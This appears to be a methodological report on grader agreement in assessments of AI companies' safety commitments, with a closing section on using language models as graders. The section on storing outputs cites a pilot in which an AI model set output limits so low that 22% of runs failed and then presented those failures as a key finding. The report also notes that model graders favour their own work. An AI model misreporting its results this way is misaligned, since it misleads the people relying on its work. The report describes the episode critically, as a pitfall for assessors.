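Outside reviewers may not agree with published grades either. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* compared the published grades of 108 physical therapy trials with those of an outside panel. For overall risk of bias, kappa was 0.02, which is barely better than chance. On 45 trials the published grade was "high" and the panel's was "unclear". Compliance coders face a similar choice between "not met" and "no evidence found" when a document gives too little information. Two teams with different habits could each reach consensus easily and still contradict each other.

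Training before grading looks more promising. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* randomly assigned four inexperienced reviewers to minimal or intensive training and compared their consensus grades on 56 trials with those of experienced reviewers. Across the tool's items, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.90 after intensive training and from 0.10 to 0.81 after minimal training. With so few reviewers, differences in ability could explain part of the gap.

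Bringing in a third person to settle disagreements may change little. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling disputes about which cells in images of dog tumours were dividing. When the original two pathologists settled the disputes together, they counted 30 more dividing cells (0.22%) than when a third pathologist decided. Software trained on either version performed almost equally well. But the two methods could produce similar totals while classifying individual cells differently, which would matter if each classification were an accusation against a company.

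A second independent panel is a stronger check. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* reports a randomised trial by Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in which two panels independently scored the same kind of fellowship application. This improved agreement and made funding decisions more reliable. An assessor who can't afford a second panel for the whole study could have a second panel adjudicate a sample of the disputes without seeing the first panel's decisions.

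### What an adjudicator can and cannot settle

Experts who adjudicate also disagree. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had people check chatbot answers to medical questions for factual errors, then sent 834 passages to adjudicators, mostly because a person or a language model had suspected an error. For 114 passages, two medical experts adjudicated independently and agreed on 81%. Alpha was only 0.05 because in nearly all the cases where they agreed, both found an error. On a different set of 203 passages, pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67%. Cecil and Freedman therefore treat an adjudicator's decision as another view of the evidence, not as the truth.

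Their results also show why adjudicating only the disputes is risky. Of the 834 passages, 389 were in the pool only because the language model flagged an error where the first readers had not. Medical experts confirmed an error in about 90% of all the passages the model flagged. Coders who agree can miss the same thing, so an assessor should also send the adjudicator a random sample of agreed pairs. If the adjudicator overturns 3 out of 50, the overturn rate for all agreed pairs is probably between 1% and 17%. That estimate is worth publishing even though it is imprecise.

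To avoid anchoring, the adjudicator should read the evidence and write down a grade before seeing the coders' grades. In *Simulation-based infection prevention and control training for medical and healthcare students*, a third reviewer read disputed articles alone before joining the discussion and did not have the final say. The adjudicator should then read both coders' full evidence and reasoning. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), which tested AI on the records of patients with a blood cancer, the adjudicator saw both annotators' answers side by side with their evidence and comments, and could choose either answer or give a third. If only one annotator had answered, the adjudicator checked that answer instead of accepting it by default. Compliance assessors should likewise check a coder's grade when the other coder writes "no evidence found".

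### Sorting disputes by cause

Cecil and Freedman ask whether an annotator missed information, chose the wrong label or genuinely disagreed. In compliance grading, assessors also need to know whether a genuine disagreement comes from the codebook or from the company's text, because they can fix only the codebook.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Remedy | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A coder rereads the entry and withdraws the grade. | Correct the entry. | One grade |
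| Missed evidence | The coders relied on different passages. | Both coders read all the passages and grade again. If the search missed a document, repeat it for other companies. | One grade |
| Unclear rule | The coders agree on what the company promised or did, but not on the grade it earns. | The adjudicator makes a ruling, the codebook's author turns it into a rule, and the coders regrade every pair it could affect. | One grade under the new rule |
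| Two supportable readings | The coders have read everything and still disagree about what the company promised or did. | Record both readings and the words that support them. | A range or a flagged grade |

Assessors should check for the causes in this order, because the first two take only minutes to rule out. To separate the other two, each coder can write down what the company promised or did and what the codebook requires for each grade. Disagreement about the first suggests the problem is in the company's text, and disagreement about the second suggests it is in the codebook.

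The adjudicator should give a range only when both readings fit the passage and the rest of the document, and should explain why neither is clearly better. Otherwise a range can become a way to avoid hard decisions. *SafeTutors* made a similar distinction when labels from two stages conflicted on 57 test questions. A senior researcher removed the 21 that were faulty and kept the 36 that were ambiguous, with a flag.

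### One dispute from start to finish

Merrow, an invented company, writes in its framework: "An independent expert will review our safety tests before each major release." The indicator is whether the framework commits the company to outside review of its safety tests before release. Under the codebook, coders grade a firm commitment "met", a commitment with significant limits "partly met" and no commitment "not met". Coder A chooses "met" and coder B chooses "not met".

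Both coders stand by their entries, so neither grade is a slip. Coder B has cited a footnote that coder A missed, which says that updates to an existing model are not major releases. After reading it, coder A still thinks the commitment is firm enough for "met". The assessor then asks both coders the two questions.

| Question | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| What did Merrow promise? | Someone outside the company will review the tests of new models. | The reviewer could be a Merrow employee from another team. |
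| What does the codebook require? | Leaving out updates is not a significant limit. | Leaving out updates is a significant limit. |

The coders therefore disagree about both the codebook and the text. The adjudicator can settle the codebook question and turn the ruling into a rule: "A commitment that exempts any kind of public release earns at most 'partly met'." The exemption matters because an update can give a model new dangerous abilities.

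The adjudicator can't settle what Merrow means by "independent", because the framework refers both to "independent laboratories" and to staff who are "independent of the product team". The grade is "partly met" if the reviewer must come from outside and "not met" if an employee will do. The assessor publishes both grades and the reading behind each. If Merrow has 30 equally weighted indicators and "partly met" earns half a point, the uncertainty changes its total by at most 1.7 percentage points.

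The new rule also affects grades that nobody disputed. Suppose both coders gave "met" to five other companies on this indicator, and two of them also exempt updates. If the coders don't regrade all five, Merrow can earn no more than "partly met" while two competitors keep "met" with the same exemption. This rule can only lower a "met", so the coders can leave the other grades alone. If the adjudicator had ruled that exemptions don't matter, the coders would have needed to recheck companies that lost credit for them. Each changed entry should show the old grade, the new grade, the rule and the date.

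### The company's right of reply

Companies know their own documents well and can point out mistakes that coders and adjudicators have missed. For the 2025 Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues sent every company its scored report, even if the company had not helped prepare it, and allowed a week for an initial response. Many companies then exchanged long emails or held meetings with the team. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising 19 points to 66.

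These are large changes for an index with a final average of 40.69. If the average gain covers all 13 companies, their mean score before replying was about 31. A few of the changes came from the team's own work to apply the criteria consistently, not from companies' requests.

The averages don't separate corrected misreadings from newly published information. An index of transparency can reasonably reward both, since publishing something new makes a company more transparent. In the 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators through the reports they prepared for the Index. A compliance study with a cut-off date has to separate them, or a company could improve its grade for last year by publishing a document this week.

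| What the company sends | What happens to the grade |
|---|---|
| A passage in the folder that the coders misread | The coders correct the grade. |
| A document that was public before the cut-off but missing from the folder | The coders add it and regrade. |
| Information published after the cut-off | The grade stays, and the assessor publishes the information as a dated update. |
| An explanation of an ambiguous sentence | The range stays, with the explanation beside it. |
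| A claim about conduct without public evidence | The grade stays, and the assessor publishes the claim as the company's statement. |

A right of reply can make individual grades more accurate and the total less accurate. Suppose coders make 12 mistakes on 100 yes-or-no indicators, six in the company's favour and six against it. The mistakes cancel out, so the total is right. The company challenges only the six that hurt it, and all six are corrected. Now 94 grades are correct instead of 88, but the total is six points too high. To counter this, someone who took no part in the original grading should also recheck a random sample of grades that favoured the company.

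Companies can also put pressure on assessors. Only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted agreed to submit reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before. Wan and colleagues say that repeated contact with companies increased trust, which may bring better information. But a team that needs companies to take part next year has a reason to grade generously this year, even if nobody asks it to. Companies with more staff can also contest more grades, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on companies' effort.

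A right of reply is still worth offering, because a wrong accusation is unfair to the company and damages the assessor's credibility. Every company should get the same deadline and reply in writing, and someone who doesn't manage relations with the companies should decide whether a reply changes a score. The assessor should publish the scores before and after the replies, with the reason for each change, so that readers can see how much the replies mattered.

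### Conflicts of interest

An assessor may also have ties to a company. Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes that their organisation, SaferAI, contributed to the process of writing G42's framework, but they don't say there whether the people who helped G42 also graded it. G42 came third of the 12 companies, with 24%, and second on risk governance.

G42 may deserve its place, since good advice should produce a better framework. But SaferAI's views also shaped the criteria, which come from work led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the assessment. A framework written with SaferAI's help could score well because it uses the concepts SaferAI looks for. Using graders who had no part in the advice would guard against favouritism, but they would still apply the same criteria. To test for that problem, another organisation would have to grade G42 with its own criteria.

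The Transparency Index has a longer list of disclosures. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead researchers, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues state that they had finalised all scores by then, that he left the project and that a colleague independently reviewed his contributions. Their timeline gives a single period, September to December, for final scoring, writing and release, so a dated log of score changes would let readers check whether scoring ended before he joined Google. Nothing published suggests favouritism, and Google's score fell by six points from 2024.

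The Stanford centres that house the Index also have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the Index's history. Wan and colleagues say these ties did not affect the results. Readers can partly check this by comparing the disclosures in IBM's public report with the criteria.

Coders should declare jobs, job applications, funding and advisory work before the assessor assigns pairs of coders to companies, and should not grade companies they have ties to. The field is small, so an assessor may not find enough qualified people without ties. In that case, at least one of the two coders for each company should have no ties to it, and the assessor should publish the total from that coder's original grades beside the final score.

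## How reliable published assessments of AI companies have been

Four assessments of AI companies describe their scoring in enough detail to compare. Only two report how often their graders agreed, and neither corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

| Assessment | Who gave the first grades | How the grades became final | Published agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two authors, each working alone on all 480 pairs | All the authors discussed each disputed pair | 75.6% |
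| Wan and colleagues | Two team members, each working alone on all 1,300 pairs | The researchers discussed each disputed pair, then companies replied | 89.4% |
| Stelling and colleagues | One researcher per area, 780 pairs in total | Two other researchers reviewed every score | None |
| Future of Life Institute, Summer 2026 | Seven experts, each grading the domains they knew | The institute averaged the grades | None |

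### Who graded, and how independently

The two coders who scored companies against the White House commitments agreed on 363 pairs and disagreed on 117. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much detail companies' documents gave. They also developed the detailed criteria during scoring, so coders using the final criteria might have agreed more often. But both coders were also authors of the study, and people who had only the written rules might have agreed less often.

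The scorers for the Transparency Index disagreed on 138 pairs. Their task was easier because most indicators measure whether a company has disclosed a particular item, and each company's evidence was in a single report.

The 2024 edition kept the 100 indicators of 2023 but used reports from the companies instead of the team's own research, and agreement barely changed, from 85.2% to 85.3%. In 2025 the team kept only nine indicators unchanged, and agreement rose to 89.4%. This suggests that the wording of the questions affected agreement more than the format of the evidence did, although the set of companies also changed.

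In Stelling and colleagues' first round of scoring, one researcher scored risk identification, risk analysis and risk treatment, and another scored risk governance. Two more then checked every score for sound reasoning and consistency between companies, and the team "iterated until disagreements were minimal". Such checks can catch many mistakes, but a reviewer who starts from someone else's score isn't grading independently, so even a count of the changed scores would not measure intercoder reliability.

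The division of work also weakens one of Stelling and colleagues' findings. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 75% for governance but no more than 54% in any other area. They suggest this is because governance can borrow established practices from other industries, but a more generous governance scorer could produce the same pattern. This problem affects the ranking of companies less, because the same researcher scored all 12 companies in each area.

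Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute read evidence on 37 indicators, then give each company one letter grade per domain. Each reviewer decides how much each indicator should count, so two reviewers could accept the same facts and still choose different grades. The institute acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely reviewers agree, but it could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

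### Reconstructing kappa

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Wan and colleagues give the two coders' separate totals, so the kappa figures below are estimates reconstructed from the average scores, not published results.

Final scores on the White House commitments average 52.3%. If each coder gave credit on about that share of pairs, chance agreement was 0.523² + 0.477² = 0.501, and kappa was (0.756 − 0.501)/(1 − 0.501) = 0.51. The estimate doesn't depend much on this assumption. If both coders had given credit on only 40% of pairs, kappa would be 0.49. If the same coder had given credit in every disagreement, and the two coders' average had stayed at 52.3%, kappa would be 0.54.

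Wang and colleagues describe their 75.6% as "substantial agreement". On Landis and Koch's scale, which applies to kappa, 0.51 is only "moderate".

For the 2025 Transparency Index, kappa is 0.78 if calculated from the final average score of 40.69%, and 0.75 if calculated from the average of about 31% before the companies replied. The lower estimate is probably closer because the scorers worked before those replies, but both count as "substantial" agreement. The final averages of the earlier editions give a kappa of about 0.68 for 2023 (average 37%) and 0.70 for 2024 (average 58%).

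These estimates slightly overstate how reliably the coders graded individual indicators within a company. Two coders who knew only that IBM discloses a lot and xAI discloses little would agree more often than the overall average implies. Estimating chance agreement separately for each company lowers the figure for the White House study to about 0.40. For the Index, using the average scores of its high, middle and low groups gives about 0.73. Both figures may be somewhat too low, because the final scores are probably more spread out than the coders' initial scores.

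### From disagreements to rankings

A disagreement rate also gives a rough error rate. Two coders disagree on a yes-or-no indicator when exactly one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a share *e* of pairs, independently and equally often whichever answer is right, they disagree on a share *d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*). Solving for *e* gives:

*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2*d*))/2

On a score made up of *n* indicators, one coder's random mistakes then produce a standard error of √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*).

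The last three rows of the table show how far apart two companies' scores must be before random error is an unlikely explanation. Two companies that deserved the same score would differ by more than this amount in about 5% of comparisons.

| | White House commitments (30 indicators) | Transparency Index 2025 (100 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed pairs | 24.4% | 10.6% |
| Implied error rate of each coder | 14.2% | 5.6% |
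| Standard error of one coder's score | 6.4 points | 2.3 points |
| Gap needed with one coder | 17.7 points | 6.4 points |
| Gap needed if discussion settles 80% of disputes correctly | 12.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Gap needed if discussion settles every dispute correctly | 7.1 points | 1.6 points |

On the White House commitments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 83%, Google 80%, Meta and Amazon 67%, and IBM 53%. A single coder's grades could reliably rank the four leaders above IBM, but not above Meta and Amazon. Five companies tied at 37%, and one coder's grades could also rank them above Apple, at 13%. Wang and colleagues list scores for 15 of their 16 companies, which makes 105 pairs. The gap is large enough for one coder to rank 58 of those pairs. If coders discuss their disagreements and settle 80% of them correctly, they could rank 80 pairs, including the four leaders above Meta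 and Amazon.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) supports finer distinctions. IBM, at 95, is far ahead of everyone else, and AI21 Labs, at 66, is 20 points above the best of the seven companies in the middle group. DeepSeek scores 32 and Alibaba 26. One coder's grades would be slightly too noisy to separate those two, but the final scores are probably reliable enough to do so. The Index's three broad groups are reliable in either case.

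Random errors also pull scores towards the middle, because a company that deserves most of the points can lose more points to errors than it can gain. With an error rate of 14.2%, a company that deserved 25 points out of 30 would get about 22 from a single coder, on average, and one that deserved 4 would get about 7. A single coder would therefore understate the difference between the best and worst companies.

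### What discussion can and cannot repair

Discussing disputes reduces errors only if it leads to the right answer more often than guessing would. Tossing a coin to settle each of the 117 disputes would have left the final error rate at 14.2%, the same as one coder's. Settling every dispute correctly would have reduced it to 2%, the share of pairs on which both coders made the same mistake by chance. Nobody has published how often the discussions reached the right answer, so the final error rate lies somewhere between 2% and 14.2%.

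Mistakes that coders make for the same reason are harder to find. For example, the White House study automatically gave companies without audio or image models credit on four watermarking indicators. Two coders who follow that rule will always agree on the credit, so they never discuss it. Nine of the 16 companies had no such models, so the rule could account for 36 of the coders' 363 agreements if they applied it from the start. In that case, they agreed on 327 of the other 444 pairs, or 73.6%.

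The standard errors above also assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. But a coder who reads a company's vague language generously on one indicator may do the same on many others. If a coder's errors on the same company have a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error rises from 6.4 to 10.0 points in the White House study and from 2.3 to 5.6 points in the Index. The Index therefore loses much of the benefit of having 100 indicators.

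Some errors occur after grading. Wang and colleagues report an average of 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the scores they list for those companies average 77.2%. The difference equals about five indicators across the six companies. If the whole error is in one company's listed score, that score is 17 points too high, which is about OpenAI's lead over Meta. The comparisons above use the listed scores and could change slightly once the error is corrected. Assessors can avoid such errors by using a script to calculate every published total from the final grades.

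The average Transparency Index score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Random coder error can't explain this fall, because it would typically move an average across 13 companies by less than one point. The fall reflects stricter questions as well as less disclosure, since 91 indicators were new or altered. One coder's random errors in the two years could produce Google's six-point drop, but not Meta's 29-point drop.

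### Close results without an agreement figure

For the other two assessments, the best available check is to ask how small a change in the grading would alter the result.

The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 2.28 out of 4.3 in Summer 2026, lowering its grade from C+ to C because a C+ requires 2.3. If six reviewers graded each domain, and one of them had raised one of OpenAI's domain grades by a full letter, its overall score would have risen by 1/36, or about 0.03, and it would have kept its C+. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, a difference too small to support ranking one above the other.

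Google DeepMind's lead over Meta, 2.01 to 1.32, is much more reliable. Google DeepMind had the higher grade in all six domains, so the order doesn't depend on any single domain or generous grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found almost the same gap a year earlier, with 1.76 for Google DeepMind and 1.06 for Meta. This agreement is encouraging, but the editions aren't independent. The institute used many of the same indicators and much the same panel from its Winter 2025 edition to Summer 2026, and reviewers may remember earlier results.

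In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%, and several other companies are within a few points of each other. No one has published a figure for how much those scores would change with a different scorer. But Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so another team could measure this by grading a random sample from the frameworks and comparing the results. That team would have to grade the sample before reading the published reasoning, or it would only be reviewing the existing scores.

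### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, a one-person scorecard (Stein-Perlman, 2025), gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The grading in at least one of these assessments may have been unreliable, or the two may measure different things.

Stelling and colleagues favour the second explanation. They graded only the text of the frameworks, and found that Meta's was more explicit about how a threat could develop and how the company would monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on discretionary wording. AI Lab Watch covers companies' conduct more broadly. Stein-Perlman gives Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% on planning for dangerous capabilities, and 13% and 0% on sharing information about incidents and risks. A company can score badly on both measures and still have a fairly detailed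 framework.

The Future of Life Institute's Safety Frameworks domain uses the indicators and evidence of SaferAI, the organisation behind the Stelling assessment, but the institute's own panel does the scoring. If the disagreement comes mainly from measuring different things, Google DeepMind and Meta should have closer grades in that domain than in most others. They do, with a C for Google DeepMind and a C− for Meta. Their grades are nearly as close in governance and accountability (C− and D+), but they differ by at least a full letter in the other four domains, including information sharing (B− and D+) and current harms (C and D−).

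The panel still put Google DeepMind ahead on frameworks, though. The reversal doesn't show that either set of graders made a mistake, because both companies had revised their frameworks by then and the reviewers could weigh the indicators differently. But it is a reason to check how certain the original ranking was.

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind was not firm. The four area scores count equally and average 21.25% for Meta and 20.5% for Google DeepMind, so a different grade on one criterion could reverse the order. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which uses the same scoring structure, gives coverage of known risks from the literature 5% of the total weight. Moving Google DeepMind from 25% ("partially" addressed) to 50% ("moderately" addressed) on a criterion with that weight would add 1.25 points and put it ahead. Stelling and colleagues distinguish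 those two grades only loosely.

Earlier scores also suggest that changes in grading could matter this much. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute sheet showed 33% for Meta and 17% for Google DeepMind on risk identification. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 23% and 22%. Google DeepMind published a new framework in between, which may explain its gain. Meta did not publish its next labelled version until 2026, so its ten-point drop may reflect a change in the criteria, their weights or the scoring. A ten-point drop in one area lowers the overall score by 2.5 points, more than three times Meta's lead.

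The difference between 21% and 5% for Meta therefore comes mostly from what the two assessments measure, and Meta's and Google DeepMind's scores in the Stelling assessment are too close to rank reliably. The matching 20% scores for Google DeepMind aren't evidence of agreement, because the two assessments use different questions and weights. AI Lab Watch doesn't provide scores from a second coder to check its own. Its author says in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he doesn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly sees the site as a collection of information. Readers should probably start with the evidence for each company rather than the total.

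### Other studies that report agreement

Even assessments with many graders can report reliability better, by showing how often graders disagreed and by how much. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used 16 volunteers to code how reports on AI models covered seven categories of social impact. Different pairs of volunteers independently coded 390 items a second time. Ordinal alpha was 0.75 for reports published when a model came out and 0.83 for later ones. The volunteers gave the same grade on 85.4% of items and were within one point on 96.2%. Only two items differed by three points, the largest possible difference.

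In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision disclosed the changes to its commitments. Two language models graded a sample of 50 commitments that Zhu had already coded with help from another model. Their agreement with Zhu's final codes (alpha) was 0.94 and 1.00 on whether a change was material, but only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the company had announced the change, partly announced it or left it out.

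The main finding depends on the judgment with the lower alpha, so quoting only the higher alphas would have misled readers. Zhu also shows how the results vary with the grader. By the final codes, companies had not fully announced 58% of the material changes in the sample, compared with 52% and 55% by the two models' codes. The share of changes that weakened a commitment was 85% by the final codes, and 78% and 77% by the models' codes. Although the percentages differ, all three sets of codes support the conclusions that companies do not fully announce many changes and that most changes weaken their commitments.

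One of Zhu's checks shows again why an agreement coefficient should be reported with raw agreement. When a model regraded 249 disputed commitments without seeing the earlier codes, it matched 93% of them on materiality, but alpha was only 0.43 because nearly all the changes were material. The study's main weakness is that no other person coded independently. Zhu wrote the codebook and settled the disputes, and every model came from Anthropic, so the models may share mistakes that can't be detected from their agreement.

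No assessment of compliance with the EU Code of Practice or SB 53 appears to have published a figure for how often its graders agreed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford, finds relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the Code's safety and security measures, but states that it is not meant to indicate legal compliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, citing how new the frameworks are, the shortage of public information and the lack of standardised external audits.

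Coders will probably agree less about whether a company has followed its own framework than they did for the Transparency Index. They have to judge the company's conduct, often from vague promises and incomplete evidence. Assessing the White House commitments was a more similar task, and two coders from that study's own author team disagreed on almost one pair in four.

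## Setting up a language model as a grader

Many assessors can't afford a second human coder for every company–indicator pair. A language model given the codebook and the evidence can grade hundreds of pairs in minutes for a few dollars. It can also make the same mistake hundreds of times, so the assessor needs a set-up in which people can check every grade.

### The procedure, step by step

The assessor first chooses one dated version of a model, because a developer can later attach a general product name to a different model. The assessor also keeps the settings constant, including the temperature (how much the output varies at random), the amount of reasoning, the maximum length of the output and access to tools. Web search should be off so that the model grades only the evidence in the folder.

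Each request asks the model to grade one company on one indicator. It contains the full codebook entry and the numbered passages that the entry allows as evidence, with nothing about other companies or earlier grades. A new session for each request prevents one grade from influencing the next.

The request requires a quotation first, then an answer on each element of the rule. A language model writes its output in order, so if it gives the grade first, it may then choose a quotation only to defend that grade. This order matters less for models that reason before answering, but the quotation still gives a person something to check. For Pellam, the invented company whose outside tests began a week before launch and finished in June, a correct output would contain the following.

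| Field | Entry for Pellam |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "Larch Security began testing the model for cyberattack skills a week before our May launch. It finished in June" |
| Did outside testing finish before release? | No |
| Does the evidence name the tester? | Yes |
| Did the tester use the released version? | Yes, because coders read "the model" as the released version |
| Does the evidence name a test and its outcome? | Cannot tell, because the passage only points to a report |
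| Grade, worked out by a script | Not met |

The script can work out the grade because the codebook specifies which answers earn which grade. The "cannot tell" answer is also useful because it shows that the searcher should have put Larch Security's report in the folder.

A second script then looks for the quotation in the numbered passage. It should ignore differences in spacing, line breaks and the style of quotation marks, but nothing else. If the quotation is not there, the assessor rejects the output and runs the request again. If the second attempt also fails, a person takes over.

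This check catches invented quotations but not misleading ones. If the model had quoted only Pellam's first sentence and answered that testing took place before release, the quotation would have passed. Asking the model to quote whole sentences, plus the sentence before and after, makes misleading quotations less likely. The check also can't verify an answer of "no evidence found", which has no quotation to look for, so a person should reread a sample of those pairs.

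"Cannot tell", unlike "no evidence found", means the folder contains relevant passages but they don't settle the question. Without this option, the model has to guess on unclear pairs, and those guesses can't be told apart from its other grades. But the option can make a grader look better than it is. If a grader declines 20 of 100 pairs and matches the human coder on 72 of the other 80, agreement is 90% on the pairs it graded and 72% if the declined pairs count as failures. The assessor should publish both figures.

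Finally, the assessor stores every request and output, including failed outputs, with the date, model version and settings. Otherwise, a failed run can be mistaken for a result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated these failures as a key finding about the models. In a compliance study, the same mistake would mean recording a cut-off output as "no evidence found".

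### Simple and elaborate instructions compared

An assessor might expect a model to grade better with more elaborate instructions. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research institute RAND, tested this with five methods:

- **Single rubric:** one request contains the task, the scoring scale and the text to grade.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona, explicit rules and examples.
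- **List of items:** the model checks each required item in a separate request, and the results are added up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm sets their weights using artificial examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy repeatedly adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

Experts had already scored all the material, which consisted of 235 school essays, 596 responses to harmful requests, 48 long biology answers and 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The graders were Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. The table shows how far GPT-4.1's scores were from the experts' scores, on average, as a share of the scale.

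| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best on every task. On the DNA orders, which experts scored from 0 to 6, an error of 0.038 is about a quarter of a point. Metaprompting made little difference on essays but more than quadrupled the error on harmful requests. Dev and colleagues think the added detail may have introduced noise, and that prompt optimisation fitted the artificial examples too closely. After optimisation, four of the five models had the same error of 0.188 on the DNA orders, so the new instructions may have made them give nearly every log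 the same score.

Checking items separately helped the smaller models on the biology answers, some of which had to cover up to 22 points. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, while GPT-4.1's rose slightly, possibly by chance.

For compliance grading, these results favour giving the model the codebook entry as its author wrote it, without asking another model to improve it. They are not evidence against splitting an indicator into yes-or-no elements, because RAND's decomposition used subcriteria invented by a model and weights determined by artificial examples. A codebook's author chooses elements for a reason and can test them on real passages.

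The results may not carry over fully to grading safety policies. None of the tasks involved finding a hedged promise in a long policy document. Dev and colleagues ran each method only once, at a temperature of zero, and left out reasoning models, partly because many of them don't allow that setting. The models they used are also several generations old. The single rubric is therefore a sensible starting point, but the pilot should compare it with at least one alternative.

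RAND also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts. The model's error was 3 percentage points lower than three administrative assistants' on the essays, and not significantly different from three research assistants' on the biology answers. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in 10 seconds for $0.19, while a person took five hours and cost $300. Six people are too few to establish that a model can replace non-expert graders in general, but a different sample would not eliminate the difference in cost.

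### PASTA: checking documents against laws

*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) presents a closer parallel to compliance grading, a tool for small teams that want to check their own AI system against several laws. The user describes the system in a model card with 23 sections, and the tool pairs each section with each article of each law. A model first scores how relevant the section is to the article, from 0 to 5, and the tool drops pairs that score 0 or 1. Claude Sonnet 4 then scores the remaining pairs from 0 (no violation) to 5 (clear violation) and gives a reason for each score.

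With five laws, including the EU AI Act and California's consumer privacy law, the relevance filter cut 4,907 pairs to 2,204, a 55.1% reduction. Yang and colleagues report the reduction as 44.9%, but that is the share of pairs that remained. A full check took less than two minutes and cost about $3.

The tool puts 10 to 15 pairs in each request to save money. With more than 15, its outputs became shorter and less accurate, and they often left out important details of the law. An assessor with a few hundred pairs has little reason to take that risk.

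PASTA's scale mostly measures how sure the grader is that there is a violation, rather than how serious it is. A 2 means that the section is vague, a 3 that it may lead to a violation, a 4 that a violation is probable, and a 5 that the section explicitly describes one. A trivial but explicit breach would therefore score higher than a grave but uncertain one. In a sample output, a farming tool gets a 3 because its name, "Crop Health Monitor", might imply real-time monitoring that it doesn't do. A codebook should avoid this problem by recording confidence in a separate column.

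To validate PASTA, three lawyers independently scored 324 pairs, made by pairing each of 18 articles with each of 18 model-card sections. The lawyers agreed moderately with one another, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical scores) of 0.59. PASTA's violation scores were within one point of the lawyers' median on 94% of pairs and had a rank correlation of 0.63 with that median.

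The 94% makes PASTA look more accurate than it is, because its errors were smallest on the many pairs where the lawyers saw little or no violation. If the lawyers had scored nine in ten pairs 0 or 1, a tool that always gave 0 would have been within one point at least 90% of the time. As the lawyers' scores rose, PASTA's increasingly fell below them. Yang and colleagues describe this as conservative, but it makes PASTA lenient in the cases that matter most to an assessor looking for broken promises.

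### Repeated runs and mixed panels

Running the same request several times shows which grades are unstable. A pair that gets "met" three times and "partly met" twice is probably close to a boundary, and a person should look at it. Identical results are weaker evidence that a grade is stable, because if a model gives a different grade 20% of the time, five runs will still all match 33% of the time.

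Agreement among runs is weak evidence that a grade is right, because every run uses the same model and usually repeats its misreadings. *AI与人* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes a study of 761 undergraduate essays from three British universities. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same marks when they graded an essay again, but their accuracy against the examiners' marks was only 35% to 65%, depending on the set-up.

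Taking the most common grade from several runs corrects occasional mistakes but reinforces consistent ones. If a model grades a pair correctly on 70% of runs, the majority of five runs is right 84% of the time, but if it grades the pair correctly on only 30% of runs, the majority is right 16% of the time.

A panel of models from different developers can expose a misreading that only one of them makes. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, combined the votes of five models from different families on whether a text had followed precise instructions. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each member and less biased towards the members' own work, though some bias remained. Criteria on which models often disagreed were more prone to this bias, so low agreement in a panel is a useful warning that an indicator may be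 prone to it.

But a unanimous panel can still be wrong, because its models may share the same biases. Pombal and colleagues note that most models are probably related to some degree, since developers use similar training data or train one model on another's outputs. In the essay study, all three models rewarded longer texts, wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, so a panel of the three would have agreed on that preference.

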